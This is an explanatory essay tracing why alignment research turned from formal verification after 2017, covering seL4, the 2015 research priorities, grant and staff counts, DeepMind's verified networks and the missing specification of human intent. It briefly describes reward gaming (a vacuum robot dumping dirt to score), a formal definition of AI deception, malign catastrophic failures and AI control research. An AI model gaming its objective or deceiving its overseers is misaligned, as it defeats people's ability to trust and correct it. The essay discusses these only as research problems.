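# Why AI alignment researchers turned away from formal verification after 2017

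## What formal verification is and what was asked of it in 2015

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a specification, which is a requirement written in a formal language. Computer scientists have attempted such proofs on operating systems since the late 1970s. In 2015, an AI research agenda, backed by an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, named verification as one of four ways to make AI systems robust. Within a few years, alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, had mostly moved to other methods, especially experiments on trained language models. The reasons have a lot to do with what a proof about a program does and does not establish, which a program of a few lines can show.

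### A proof about a small program

The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses the example of a program that computes the absolute value of an integer. Given x, the program returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The programmer adds one line stating that the result y satisfies 0 ≤ y. This line is a postcondition, a statement that must be true whenever the program returns, and here it is the whole specification.

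A tester could run the program on 3, −3, 0 and perhaps a thousand random numbers, but would learn only how it behaves on those numbers. A proof can cover every integer with two cases. If x is negative, the program returns −x, which is positive. If x is zero or more, the program returns x itself. In both cases, 0 ≤ y. Programs with loops usually need induction too, which means showing that a property holds at zero and that if it holds for any n, it also holds for n + 1. The property then holds for every natural number.

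The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, though, and the specification can be incomplete. If the programmer replaces the body of the program with a single instruction that sets y to 0, the program no longer uses x, but Dafny still accepts it, correctly, because 0 ≤ 0. To rule this out, the programmer has to add to the specification that y equals x when x is zero or more, and −x when x is negative.

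Some programs also need a precondition, which is a statement about their inputs. Another example in the guide takes x and y and returns x + y, called "more", and x − y, called "less". Its specification is less < x < more. Dafny rejects the program because the specification is false whenever y is zero or negative. Once the programmer adds the precondition 0 < y, the proof succeeds, and whoever calls the program must guarantee that y is positive.

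Other assumptions are easier to miss. Dafny's integers are mathematical integers, with no largest or smallest value. An ordinary Java integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart, and Java's absolute-value function returns it unchanged, still negative. Java's developers call this "surprising, but true" in OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a request for a safer version of the function. A similar bug went unnoticed for years in a textbook program for searching a sorted list. Jon Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it before *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported the bug. The program adds two positions in the list to find the midpoint, and in a very long list the sum exceeds the largest integer the machine can hold. According to *a survey of binary search*, programmers have since disputed whether the fault lies in the algorithm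 or in the integer type.

### The tools

People usually produce such proofs with software. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, checks every step of a proof that a person writes. Writing the proof takes ingenuity, but the method works for nearly any property a person can state. An automatic solver, such as the Z3 solver that Dafny relies on, takes a formula and searches for a proof or a counterexample. This saves a great deal of labour when the solver finishes, but when it does not, the user often cannot tell whether the claim is false or just hard to prove.

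A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a stated set. For instance, it might try to prove that changing an image by less than a certain amount never changes the label the network gives it. Neural network verification was a small field in 2015. That year's research agenda covers it in half a sentence and cites three works, none later than 2010.

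### What a theorem about an AI system promises

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. In the example with "more" and "less", φ is 0 < y and ψ is less < x < more. For a warehouse robot, φ might state how large its sensor errors can be and how fast people walk, and ψ might state that the robot never touches anyone.

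A system with such a theorem behind it can still go wrong in two ways. First, φ may be false in the real world. People sometimes run, and the theorem doesn't cover a warehouse where they do. Second, ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues use an example from the AI textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and is able to empty its dirt container. It scores best by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. A proof would not catch this, because the robot does exactly what ψ requires. The fix is to have ψ require a clean floor instead. The two faults can also combine, when a requirement that would have been harmless under φ leads to harm once φ fails.

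A 2025 LessWrong essay, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, distinguishes two gaps. The spec-implementation gap is the difference between what a program does and what its specification says, and a proof can close it. The world-spec gap is the difference between the specification, together with its assumptions, and the real world, and a proof about the program does not narrow it. Java's negative absolute value and the vacuum cleaner are both examples of the world-spec gap, the first because of a false φ and the second because of a bad ψ. Russell and colleagues make nearly the same distinction with two questions that engineers ask. Verification is about "Did I build the system right?" and validity is about "Did I build the right system?"

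### seL4, a full proof and its price

The microkernel seL4 is the best measure of what it takes to close the spec-implementation gap in a working system. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. seL4 consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle to prove that the C code does only what a formal description of the kernel allows.

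They worked with three descriptions of the kernel, from general to detailed. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which chooses the next task to run, pick any task that is ready. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype in the language Haskell, makes it pick the ready task with the highest priority, with tasks of equal priority taking turns. The C code carries out that rule with pointers and queues. The team proved that each more detailed version does only what the more general one before it permits, a property called refinement. Together, the two proofs show that the C code does only what the abstract specification permits. It follows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no program running on top of it, buggy or malicious, can subvert it with malformed requests.

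The seL4 team assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and cache management were correct, and did not verify the code that starts the kernel. *Proof Statistics*, Trustworthy Systems' own summary, counts 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C as verified.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, or nine times as much. Roughly 9 of those went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to need only 6. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, about 23 for every line of C. This was expensive by the standards of ordinary software, but rather cheap for software that must not fail. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) put the cost of kernel and proof together at $362 per line of code, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000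 per line for a high grade of conventional security certification that gives less assurance. (The 2009 paper has $10,000 for the same rule of thumb, but the group's summary page agrees with the lower figure.)

Verification also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a version for other processors had exposed before it began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typing errors, some of which could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

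Keeping the proof up to date takes additional work, and the amount varies widely. When the team added a system call that bundled a few existing ones, writing the code took a day and repairing the proof took less than a person-week. Another change altered less than 5 per cent of the code but broke properties on which much of the proof relied, and re-verification took about a person-year.

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification, and they agreed. Their defence was that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code and much easier to reason about. By 2014 they had a better defence, because they had also proved that one program cannot alter or read another's data without permission, which is closer to what a buyer of a secure kernel wants. These proofs took 4.1 person-years, far less than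 the original, because the team could mostly reason about the abstract specification and use refinement to extend the results to the code. Removing the compiler from the list of assumptions took a further two person-years. People can therefore narrow the world-spec gap for a kernel by patient work, since they know fairly well what they want from one and can state it in logic.

### The 2015 research priorities

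seL4 was the first example Russell and colleagues gave of how far verification had come. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, heads the Future of Life Institute. An early version of their text, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), bears the date 23 January 2015, and *AI Magazine* published the article later that year. Beside verification and validity it lists security, meaning protection against manipulation by outsiders, and control, meaning the ability of people to correct a system after it has begun to run.

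The most modest request in 2015 was for formally verified software and hardware for AI systems to run on. The seL4 microkernel had shown that this was feasible. It would remove whole classes of bugs, but it would not prove anything about the AI itself.

They also wanted proofs about the AI's design, and hoped to get them by composition. An engineer would build an agent from separate modules, such as a predictive model, a set of goals and a learning component, prove a guarantee for each, and derive a guarantee for the whole from how the modules connect. Dafny already works like this on a small scale. When it checks a program that calls the absolute-value routine, it uses the routine's postcondition without looking at its code. Russell and colleagues admitted that nobody had the formal "algebra" needed to define and compare such designs for agents.

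Ordinary software is proved correct with respect to a fixed, known machine, whereas a robot acts in surroundings that its designer knows only in part, which makes φ difficult to write down. Russell and colleagues suggested proving instead that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. But designers who lack knowledge also tend to let the system learn, which makes verification harder still, because the proof must cover behaviour that does not yet exist when the engineer writes the program. Statistical learning theory offers some guarantees, called "probably approximately correct" bounds, which state that with high probability a learner's error will stay below a chosen limit. Russell and colleagues judged that these bounds hold mostly in unrealistic settings, for example where every training case is an independent draw from one unchanging source, and that they require prohibitive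 amounts of data even there. They wrote that much remained to be done before anyone could be confident that a learning agent would come to satisfy its design criteria in realistic conditions.

For the long term, they asked for proofs about systems that modify or improve themselves, perhaps many times. They noted that Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious method, and they did not know whether anyone could overcome this. They also asked for a general theory connecting formal specifications to physical states of affairs, because engineers often struggle to apply verification to physical systems. They thought such a theory might make it possible to demonstrate rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds of action.

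The most far-reaching concession concerns the specification, ψ. Russell and colleagues report a common observation from software verification that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. Dafny's guide, by contrast, says specifications are often shorter and simpler to write than the code, which is true for absolute values. The specification also can't be verified, because proving that satisfying ψ leads to beneficial behaviour would require a second, formal definition of "beneficial", and there is none. Russell and colleagues therefore treated the choice of ψ as a separate research problem, which they called validity, and suggested that for very capable systems it might be more practical to have the machine learn people's values than to write them down.

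## How far verification faded, and where it did not

The claim that alignment researchers turned away from verification could mean that its share of their work fell, that fewer of them did it, or that it had never been more than a small part of the field. The share can fall even if nobody leaves. If ten people work on proofs while the field grows from a hundred people to a thousand, their share drops from 10% to 1%.

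There seems to be no count of alignment research by method for the years around 2017. The evidence consists of some grant lists, rough staff estimates from 2024 and 2025, and what happened to a few teams. Lists of research priorities are no substitute, because verification has stayed on them, and a topic can stay on a list when hardly anyone works on it. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still has a section on verification, alongside one on specification and one on design. The verification section's subtitle, "Assessing if the system works as specified", also describes testing.

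### What the 2015 money paid for

A grant programme funded mainly by Elon Musk supported the 2015 agenda. According to Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker that co-funded the round, reported contributing $1,186,000. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the agenda with two others, helped run the call for proposals and later joined Open Philanthropy as a program officer. The round is therefore a fair guide to what researchers proposed when people close to the agenda were funding the work.

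At least three of the 37 projects, or about 8 per cent, had verification in their titles. Alex Aiken at Stanford proposed to verify the mathematics inside AI software, André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon to speed up proofs about AI-controlled machines such as cars, and Ramana Kumar at Cambridge to apply verification to systems that reason about themselves. Some others used formal methods under different titles, so the true share is probably a little higher, but most of the programme was about other subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million for a strategic research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, $180,000 for a project on the governance of autonomous machines and $69,000 for one on the future of work.

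Related work at Stanford gives an idea of what such a project could deliver. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) used the proof assistant Lean to build Certigrad, a program for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each guided by an estimate of which direction reduces its errors. The researchers proved that Certigrad's estimates are correct on average. This closes a spec-implementation gap in the training software, but it doesn't prove anything about how the trained network behaves. Bugs in training software are hard to notice because a network trained with slightly wrong estimates often still works fairly well.

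The institute's second round, in 2018, gave about $2 million to ten projects on more general AI. At least one, Dorsa Sadigh's at Stanford, had verification in its title. One project in ten in 2018 and three in 37 in 2015 are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a collapse. They suggest that verification was a minority interest from the start, even in a programme built on an agenda that listed it first among four kinds of robustness research.

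### The middle years

The Alignment Newsletter is the best source of raw data on the period in which most of the change is supposed to have happened. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started it in 2018 to summarise new alignment work, and the public spreadsheet of its summaries has a category called "Verification". Nobody appears to have published a count of these entries by year. Such a count would help a good deal, but it would be biased towards what a few editors thought worth summarising for readers interested in alignment.

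In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. "Safety by design", their category for systems built to have strong guarantees, was one of three categories with few or no papers, and they did not expect the companies' incentives to change this. The count covers only public papers from three companies. It also begins after most of the supposed move away from verification, so it can show that verification was nearly absent at these companies by 2022, but not that it had been present earlier.

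### People and papers since 2024

The only staff estimates that separate out something like verification come from a yearly survey of the field, most recently Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Its nearest category is guaranteed safe AI, a 2024 proposal to pair an AI system with a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a program that uses the model to check the system against the specification. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 full-time equivalents work on this, compared with more than 500 "in some sense" on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. On these estimates, iterative alignment has at least five times as many staff as guaranteed safe AI, and perhaps fifty times as many or more.

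Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists five outputs for guaranteed safe AI among roughly 800 links, or 0.6 per cent, compared with 57 for deliberate attacks on current models. The five are a benchmark for agents, an essay, a workshop report, a benchmark for writing verified code and a toolchain for specifying and verifying code. Two neighbouring categories, with four outputs each, also rely on proofs. One concerns systems that modify themselves, and the other concerns guarantees that hold as a safety process gets more data, training time or network capacity. Including both brings the total to 13, or 1.6 per cent, if no work appears twice.

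These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of them. They gathered more than 3,000 links, used a language model to filter and sort them, and then went through them by hand. AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, pointed out that three titles listed under its name did not exist, although the links led to real papers. Such errors are a reason to distrust the details more than the orders of magnitude, but the staff figures are hardly more reliable. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), estimated that more than 1,000 people were tuning model outputs. The estimate fell by about half in a year when Arb Research thought the field was growing by 20 per cent, most likely because the reviewers changed their guess.

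The comparison also depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. Most people who tune model outputs work on product teams at AI companies, and would do so even if nobody had ever worried about very capable systems. A 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. The 2024 edition's figure of 10 to 50 people working on guaranteed safe AI would be 3 to 17 per cent of that total. The upper end of this range is at least as high as verification's share of the 2015 grants.

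The 2024 edition records more than $10 million in publicly announced funding for guaranteed safe AI in 2023 and 2024, much of it from the UK government. It lists about $6.4 million and nine people for control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, and about $700,000 for one programme on how structure forms in networks during training. The two-year total for guaranteed safe AI also exceeded the entire first round of 2015 grants across all subjects.

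The absolute amount of verification work in alignment is probably no lower now than in 2015, when the grants paid for perhaps three or four such projects. It may well have dipped in between, since the 2024 proposal brought in new people and money. Some of the people never left. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* lists Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 agenda, among those working on it. Verification's share of alignment work has probably fallen, given how much the rest of the field has grown, but the size of the fall is unknown because the 2015 figure is a share of grants and the 2025 figure is a share of links.

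### Growth outside alignment research

While alignment researchers moved to other things, neural network verification became an active field elsewhere. In 2017, researchers at Stanford presented Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Machine learning researchers then began to train networks in ways that made proofs easier. In 2020, verification researchers started a yearly competition in which programs try to prove or refute the same claims about the same networks.

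Counts of alignment research include hardly any of this work, largely because of how the papers are selected. Arb Research collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, together with papers by about 120 safety researchers and posts on alignment forums. A paper proving that an image classifier resists small changes to its input would usually contain none of those phrases and have none of those researchers as authors. The number of people working on proofs about neural networks rose sharply in this period, but someone who looked only at the alignment counts would conclude that such work had nearly died out.

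### DeepMind's robust and verified networks

Work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, came closest to joining the two fields. *Towards Robust and Verified AI* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) described a programme with three parts: searching for inputs on which a system breaks its specification, training systems to satisfy the specification, and proving that they do. This is close to what researchers had called for in the 2015 agenda, applied to the learned systems they had found so hard to cover.

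*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the main method, which gives the network a range for each pixel instead of a single value and calculates the range of every later quantity from the ranges before it. For example, if one unit of the network computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its lowest value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its highest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for the score of each label. If the lowest score for the correct label is above the highest score for every other label, this proves that no image within the original ranges can get the wrong label. The whole calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

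The ranges are often much too wide because the method doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. For example, a − a is always zero, but if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting the ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network the final ranges usually overlap too much to prove anything. To address this, Gowal and colleagues included the worst case within the ranges in the quantity that training minimizes, so the network learned both to give correct labels and to keep its ranges narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

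On handwritten digits, the researchers could prove that the network would label about 92 per cent of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they could prove this for only about 32 per cent of images, even though they allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a person would barely notice. Both figures were well ahead of earlier verified results. But the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs was low. It labelled only about half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while networks trained without any concern for proofs were by then labelling more than 95 per cent correctly.

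The team also tried to verify requirements other than keeping a label fixed. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) checked whether a network that predicts a pendulum's motion respects the law of conservation of energy. That specification comes from physics, and the specification for a label comes from the people who sorted the photographs, but neither source helps with a requirement such as "do what the user would want". Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and that this would matter more as systems became more capable. They suggested that systems might learn part of the specification from people's feedback.

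Technical work on verification continued for a while. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) presented robustness proofs for networks that had been trained without regard to range-based proofs. The share of images for which robustness could be proved rose from 1 to 88 per cent for one network on digits, and from 6 to 40 per cent for another on CIFAR-10. Several of the researchers later moved to other subjects. Sumanth Dathathri, Sven Gowal and Pushmeet Kohli, for example, were among those who published SynthID-Text in 2024, a hidden watermark that helps to identify text written by a language model.

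By 2025, Arb Research's list of safety work at Google DeepMind had 14 outputs, on subjects such as interpretability, monitoring a model's written reasoning and testing for dangerous capabilities. None was on formal verification, and no safety team in the entry focused on it. The list is a selection, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the company ended the verification programme or its members gradually moved on. Still, this is the clearest case of verification work close to alignment that shrank in absolute terms, and the programme had already made measurable progress on its own problems.

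### Doubts before and after language models

DeepMind's programme was at its height in 2018 and 2019, which does not fit well with the idea that researchers gave up on verification after 2017. The dates of the doubts about verification fit that idea even less well.

The 2015 agenda already included the most important doubts about verification, which concerned specifications, learning systems and self-improving agents. Russell and colleagues also expected verified software to remove many security flaws, but not all. They presented these doubts as research problems and still asked for more verification.

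Two papers from June 2017 strongly influenced later alignment research. In one, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn a goal from people's comparisons of short clips of its behaviour, without anyone writing the goal down. They tested this early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games. In the other, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models. Some time passed before anyone combined the two in a product, but by the end of 2017 alignment researchers had an experimental method that did not need a formal specification.

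In February 2018, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, discussed verification as one of three ways to prevent rare but disastrous failures, and listed the lack of a suitable specification among its difficulties. That November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had done much of the work on self-improving agents, announced that it had been moving to new research directions since 2017. OpenAI had released its first GPT model only in June 2018. The model had about 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and drew little attention outside language research. The timing of grants may also have mattered. Future of Life Institute (2015) planned to support the first 37 teams for up to three years, mostly from September 2015, so many of those grants would have run out in 2018 regardless of what researchers thought of verification.

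Large language models came after all this. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, six weeks before DeepMind described its verification programme. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion, and ChatGPT in November 2022. These models made the old doubt about scale much worse, because the best exact proofs of 2017 concerned networks with a few hundred units. They also made it unclear what single requirement a proof should cover, a difficulty that had not arisen for the 2015 agenda. An image classifier has one task and a fixed kind of input, so a requirement about small changes to pixels at least makes sense, but a general language model accepts any text and may write a poem, give medical advice or operate a computer. The published criticisms of guaranteed safe AI, such as those by Zvi Mowshowitz, Adam Gleave, Andrew Dickson and Ryan Greenblatt, date from this later period.

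Several groups changed direction after 2017, but their reasons for doing so were older. Russell and colleagues had published their doubts three years before the first GPT, so language models cannot have caused those doubts. Language models may explain why so few people came back to verification afterwards, since a researcher with doubts about proofs now had something else to study that was improving every year.

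## The missing specification of human intent

Of the doubts in the 2015 agenda, the one about ψ, the requirement that a system is proved to meet, is the hardest to resolve with better tools, because even a faster solver still needs ψ written in a formal language. For a general assistant, ψ would have to define what it means to do what people want, and nobody can write that definition. Researchers can prove a weaker property instead, but then the theorem covers only that property, and people who hear that the system is "verified" may believe it covers more.

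### A stable label and an honest answer

The most common requirement in neural network verification concerns an image classifier f, a particular image x\*, and a small number ε:

for every image x with |xᵢ − x\*ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, f(x) = f(x\*).

The formula means that the predicted label doesn't change when each pixel moves by at most ε. The condition on the pixels is φ and the equation is ψ. Pixel values are numbers and the labels come from a fixed list, so a verifier can work with the formula directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its example of a single task, consisting of a network that reads digits, one image, an ε and a time limit.

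Even here people disagreed about rounding, but a dispute that small is a sign that everyone agrees on the rest of the specification. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small rounding tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and in principle the judges could have counted both as right. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They still allowed a tolerance of one ten-thousandth on the network's output, but a counterexample that needed it no longer counted against a rival's proof.

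Now suppose the requirement is that an assistant's answers are honest. Requiring every answer to be true would be wrong, because an honest adviser can be mistaken, and someone selling a car can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying it passed its last inspection and leaving out that this was four years ago. Truth is also hard to verify. A program can check that 17 × 24 is 408, but no program can check the answers to most of what people ask an assistant.

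Requiring instead that the assistant say only what it believes is closer to what "honest" means, but ψ would then need a formula that picks out a belief from the billions of numbers in a trained network. Nobody has a formula that does this in general.

A third approach defines belief by behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition from earlier work, under which a speaker deceives a listener about a statement if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener has a false belief about the statement, and the speaker does not believe the statement. The definition is applied in a structural causal game, a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. In one example, a weak agent keeps another from attacking by letting it believe that the weak agent is strong. Within such a diagram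 the definition is precise, and applying it does not require looking inside the network. But somebody has to draw the diagram, and for a general assistant it would have to cover every conversation. It would also have to include what each user believes, because the same sentence could satisfy ψ with one user and violate it with another, and those beliefs are not stored anywhere in the computer.

The remaining option is to call an answer honest if a careful person who knew the relevant facts would call it honest. This seems the most promising, but a theorem would need a program to stand in for that person, and most of the serious proposals differ in where the program would come from.

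### Proofs of the wrong thing

A formula can capture only part of what people mean by fairness. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) defines fairness as requiring a network to give the same output for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex. A lender could prove this simply by never giving the network the applicant's sex. The network could still reject women more often than equally creditworthy men by relying on job titles and working hours. The theorem would be true, but certifying the network as "fair" would be misleading.

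In 2021, Quinn Dougherty, a programmer with experience of proof assistants, examined the case for verification in alignment and called false confidence a key danger. He quoted the verification researcher Greg Anderson, who said that a proof gives people a lot of confidence, so they may believe a system is safer than it is if the specification leaves out some of the bad things that can happen. Anderson considered this a classic problem in the field.

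This objection is weaker than the lack of a ψ, however. The seL4 team published a list of what its proof assumed, and a buyer who read it would have known that the proof did not cover the hardware. A narrow theorem does little harm if its readers know how narrow it is, but few would know this if the product were for the general public.

### The same problem seen from formal methods

Formal methods researchers have described the difficulty too. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues at Berkeley have worked since 2016 on "verified AI", which they define as AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. Verification requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and the group argues that AI makes all three hard to supply.

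Seshia and colleagues use the running example of a car with an automatic emergency brake, in which a neural network recognises vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. To prove that the network recognises pedestrians correctly, someone would need a formal definition of a pedestrian, which they think is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to write. They point out that any other program for the task would have the same problem, and so would programs that process natural language.

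Xie and colleagues argue that if someone could define a stop sign in terms of pixels, they could turn the definition into a detector and would not need machine learning. People train networks largely for tasks they can't describe exactly, so the systems that most need a guarantee tend to lack a specification.

Seshia and colleagues suggest starting with a requirement for the whole car, such as keeping at least a certain distance from every other object, which is fairly easy to write. Engineers can then work back to what the network has to get right. Mistaking a distant lorry for a bus, for example, doesn't matter because it won't make the car hit anything. The researchers also suggest inferring specifications from data, and using graded requirements alongside ones that are simply true or false.

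In their 2015 agenda, Russell and colleagues hoped to prove guarantees for an agent's modules and combine them, which requires a specification for each module. Seshia and colleagues accept that a perception module may never have a complete specification, but propose deriving partial constraints on it from the requirement on the whole system.

Engineers can specify a safe distance for a car because it is a number of metres. For a general assistant, requirements on the whole system are harder to specify than requirements on its parts. An engineer can write that the assistant must not delete files without permission, or that its code must compile. The whole system must leave the user and everyone else affected no worse off, and there is no comparable unit for measuring that.

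### Christiano's three ways round the problem

Paul Christiano discussed verification in his February 2018 post on rare but disastrous failures. Good average performance on the training data isn't enough to prevent these failures, because a powerful system could do irreversible damage the first time it failed. The post also covered training against an adversary that searches for failures, and methods for looking inside a model. Christiano said he worked on none of the three approaches and was writing as an outsider.

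Christiano saw two obstacles to verification. The first was the complexity of the models, which he thought was challenging but not clearly hopeless. Developers could train a model to make the proof easier, and they might only need to prove an easy property that the model satisfies by a wide margin. The second was specification, which at first sight looked to him like an "unfixable deal-breaker".

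He had already narrowed what the specification had to cover. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, rather than ordinary mistakes. He wanted a model that never produces an output its overseer, the person or system supervising it, would judge catastrophic. This requirement is much weaker than doing what people want in every respect, but it still needs a formal stand-in for the overseer.

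He first suggested training a model of the overseer and using that as the specification. He admitted that this moves the problem to the model of the overseer, but thought it helped a little because developers need that model only while they are checking the system, not while the system is in use. The model can therefore be much slower, and if slowness makes it more reliable, verification would turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one.

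The second suggestion was amplification, Christiano's proposal for building a stronger overseer out of a weaker one, for instance by letting a person split a hard question into parts and give the parts to AI assistants. If developers have a trusted model of the person and assistants they have already verified, they can combine these into a trusted model of the stronger overseer. They can then verify the next assistant against that model, use that assistant to build a still stronger overseer, and so on. The whole difficulty is then in getting the initial trusted model of a person. Christiano hoped that a narrow range of questions or weaker models would be enough for this first step, or that the process could start from some simple, explicit core of reasoning with no human in it.

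His third suggestion, verification without a specification, is the most abstract. It starts from an adversary looking for an input on which the system fails. There are far too many inputs to check each one, so verification methods shorten the work by giving the adversary more freedom than a real attacker has. DeepMind's interval method, for example, doesn't use the fact that a − a is zero, so it in effect lets the adversary choose two different values for the same a. If this stronger adversary can't change the label, a real attacker can't either.

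Christiano proposed to do the same with catastrophes. Developers would extend an external checker that recognises catastrophic outputs so that it could also classify the adversary's impossible moves, and then search for an attack. No one would have to write ψ, but it is unclear how a checker trained on real outputs should classify a case in which a has two values at once, so someone would have to decide. Christiano noted that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would no longer be a certificate in the usual sense.

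He found none of the three satisfactory on its own. Overall, he thought that both obstacles might be overcome, but that the solutions would probably be partial and need support from other methods.

Rohin Shah was less hopeful in a comment under the post. He agreed that verification could in theory pass a guarantee from one model to another, but thought it would take a great deal of resources in practice. Most verification methods are designed for specifications that can be queried quickly and as often as needed. If the specification is a model of an overseer, each query takes substantial resources.

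Christiano answered that a specification faster than the model doesn't really help, because the verifier has to deal with the model anyway. If the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should take somewhat more too. Shah accepted this and said he thought his objection came from the intuition that a worst-case guarantee should take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio should get worse as the environment gets more complex. Christiano doubted that this was true in general. Some properties are easy to satisfy, in the sense that a random model has them or that any given model has a close neighbour that does. If the behaviour being trained is hard and the safety property is easy, verification may not add much compute. Shah agreed that his point did not always hold, so it was not a clear obstacle.

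Shah also raised a worry that is harder to answer than the difficulty of proving anything about a large network. He pointed out that someone has to extend the specification to all possible inputs, although an overseer can judge only a few of them. A proof covers every input, including those where nobody knows whether the model of the overseer is right.

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose research has something in common with his third suggestion. Its researchers hope to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically by analysing its internal workings, without having to observe such a failure or produce a strict proof. In a recent overview of this work, an ARC researcher says that the plan still needs "something to align to", a mathematically well-defined function, however slow, that scores how good outputs or states of the world are. The function would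 also have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better. So ARC still needs something very like ψ, even though it has given up strict proofs. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and says that the group has spent very little time on it recently.

### Using a trained network as the specification

Xie and colleagues tried a small version of Christiano's first suggestion, although their motivation was road signs rather than alignment. They trained a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and required that whenever g detects a stop sign, the driving network f outputs the command to slow down. Since both networks are arithmetic, a verifier can treat the pair as one large formula. They call g a specification network, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies might one day supply such networks as official references.

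The tests used handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with very small networks. In the simplest traffic-sign test, f had three layers of 12 units each, g had three layers of five, and the images were 16 pixels square. One property required f to give the corresponding label whenever g detects a certain sign or digit. Another required f to be confident on realistic images, and a third required two networks to compute nearly the same function.

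By the paper's figures, the verifier proved 50 of the 2,200 tasks, all of them for the first property on traffic signs. It ran out of time on one task and found counterexamples for the rest. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, and their purpose was to show that existing tools can handle such specifications. They think the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because the images had such low resolution. The first property would also hold if g never detected the sign in any image, so a proof means little until the user checks g separately.

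The researchers also used a learned network to restrict φ. Many counterexamples to a requirement on all possible images look nothing like what a camera would record. To exclude these images, they trained a network to reproduce typical images and counted an input as realistic if the network reproduced it closely. This is sensible, but each half of the theorem then contains a trained network that nobody has specified.

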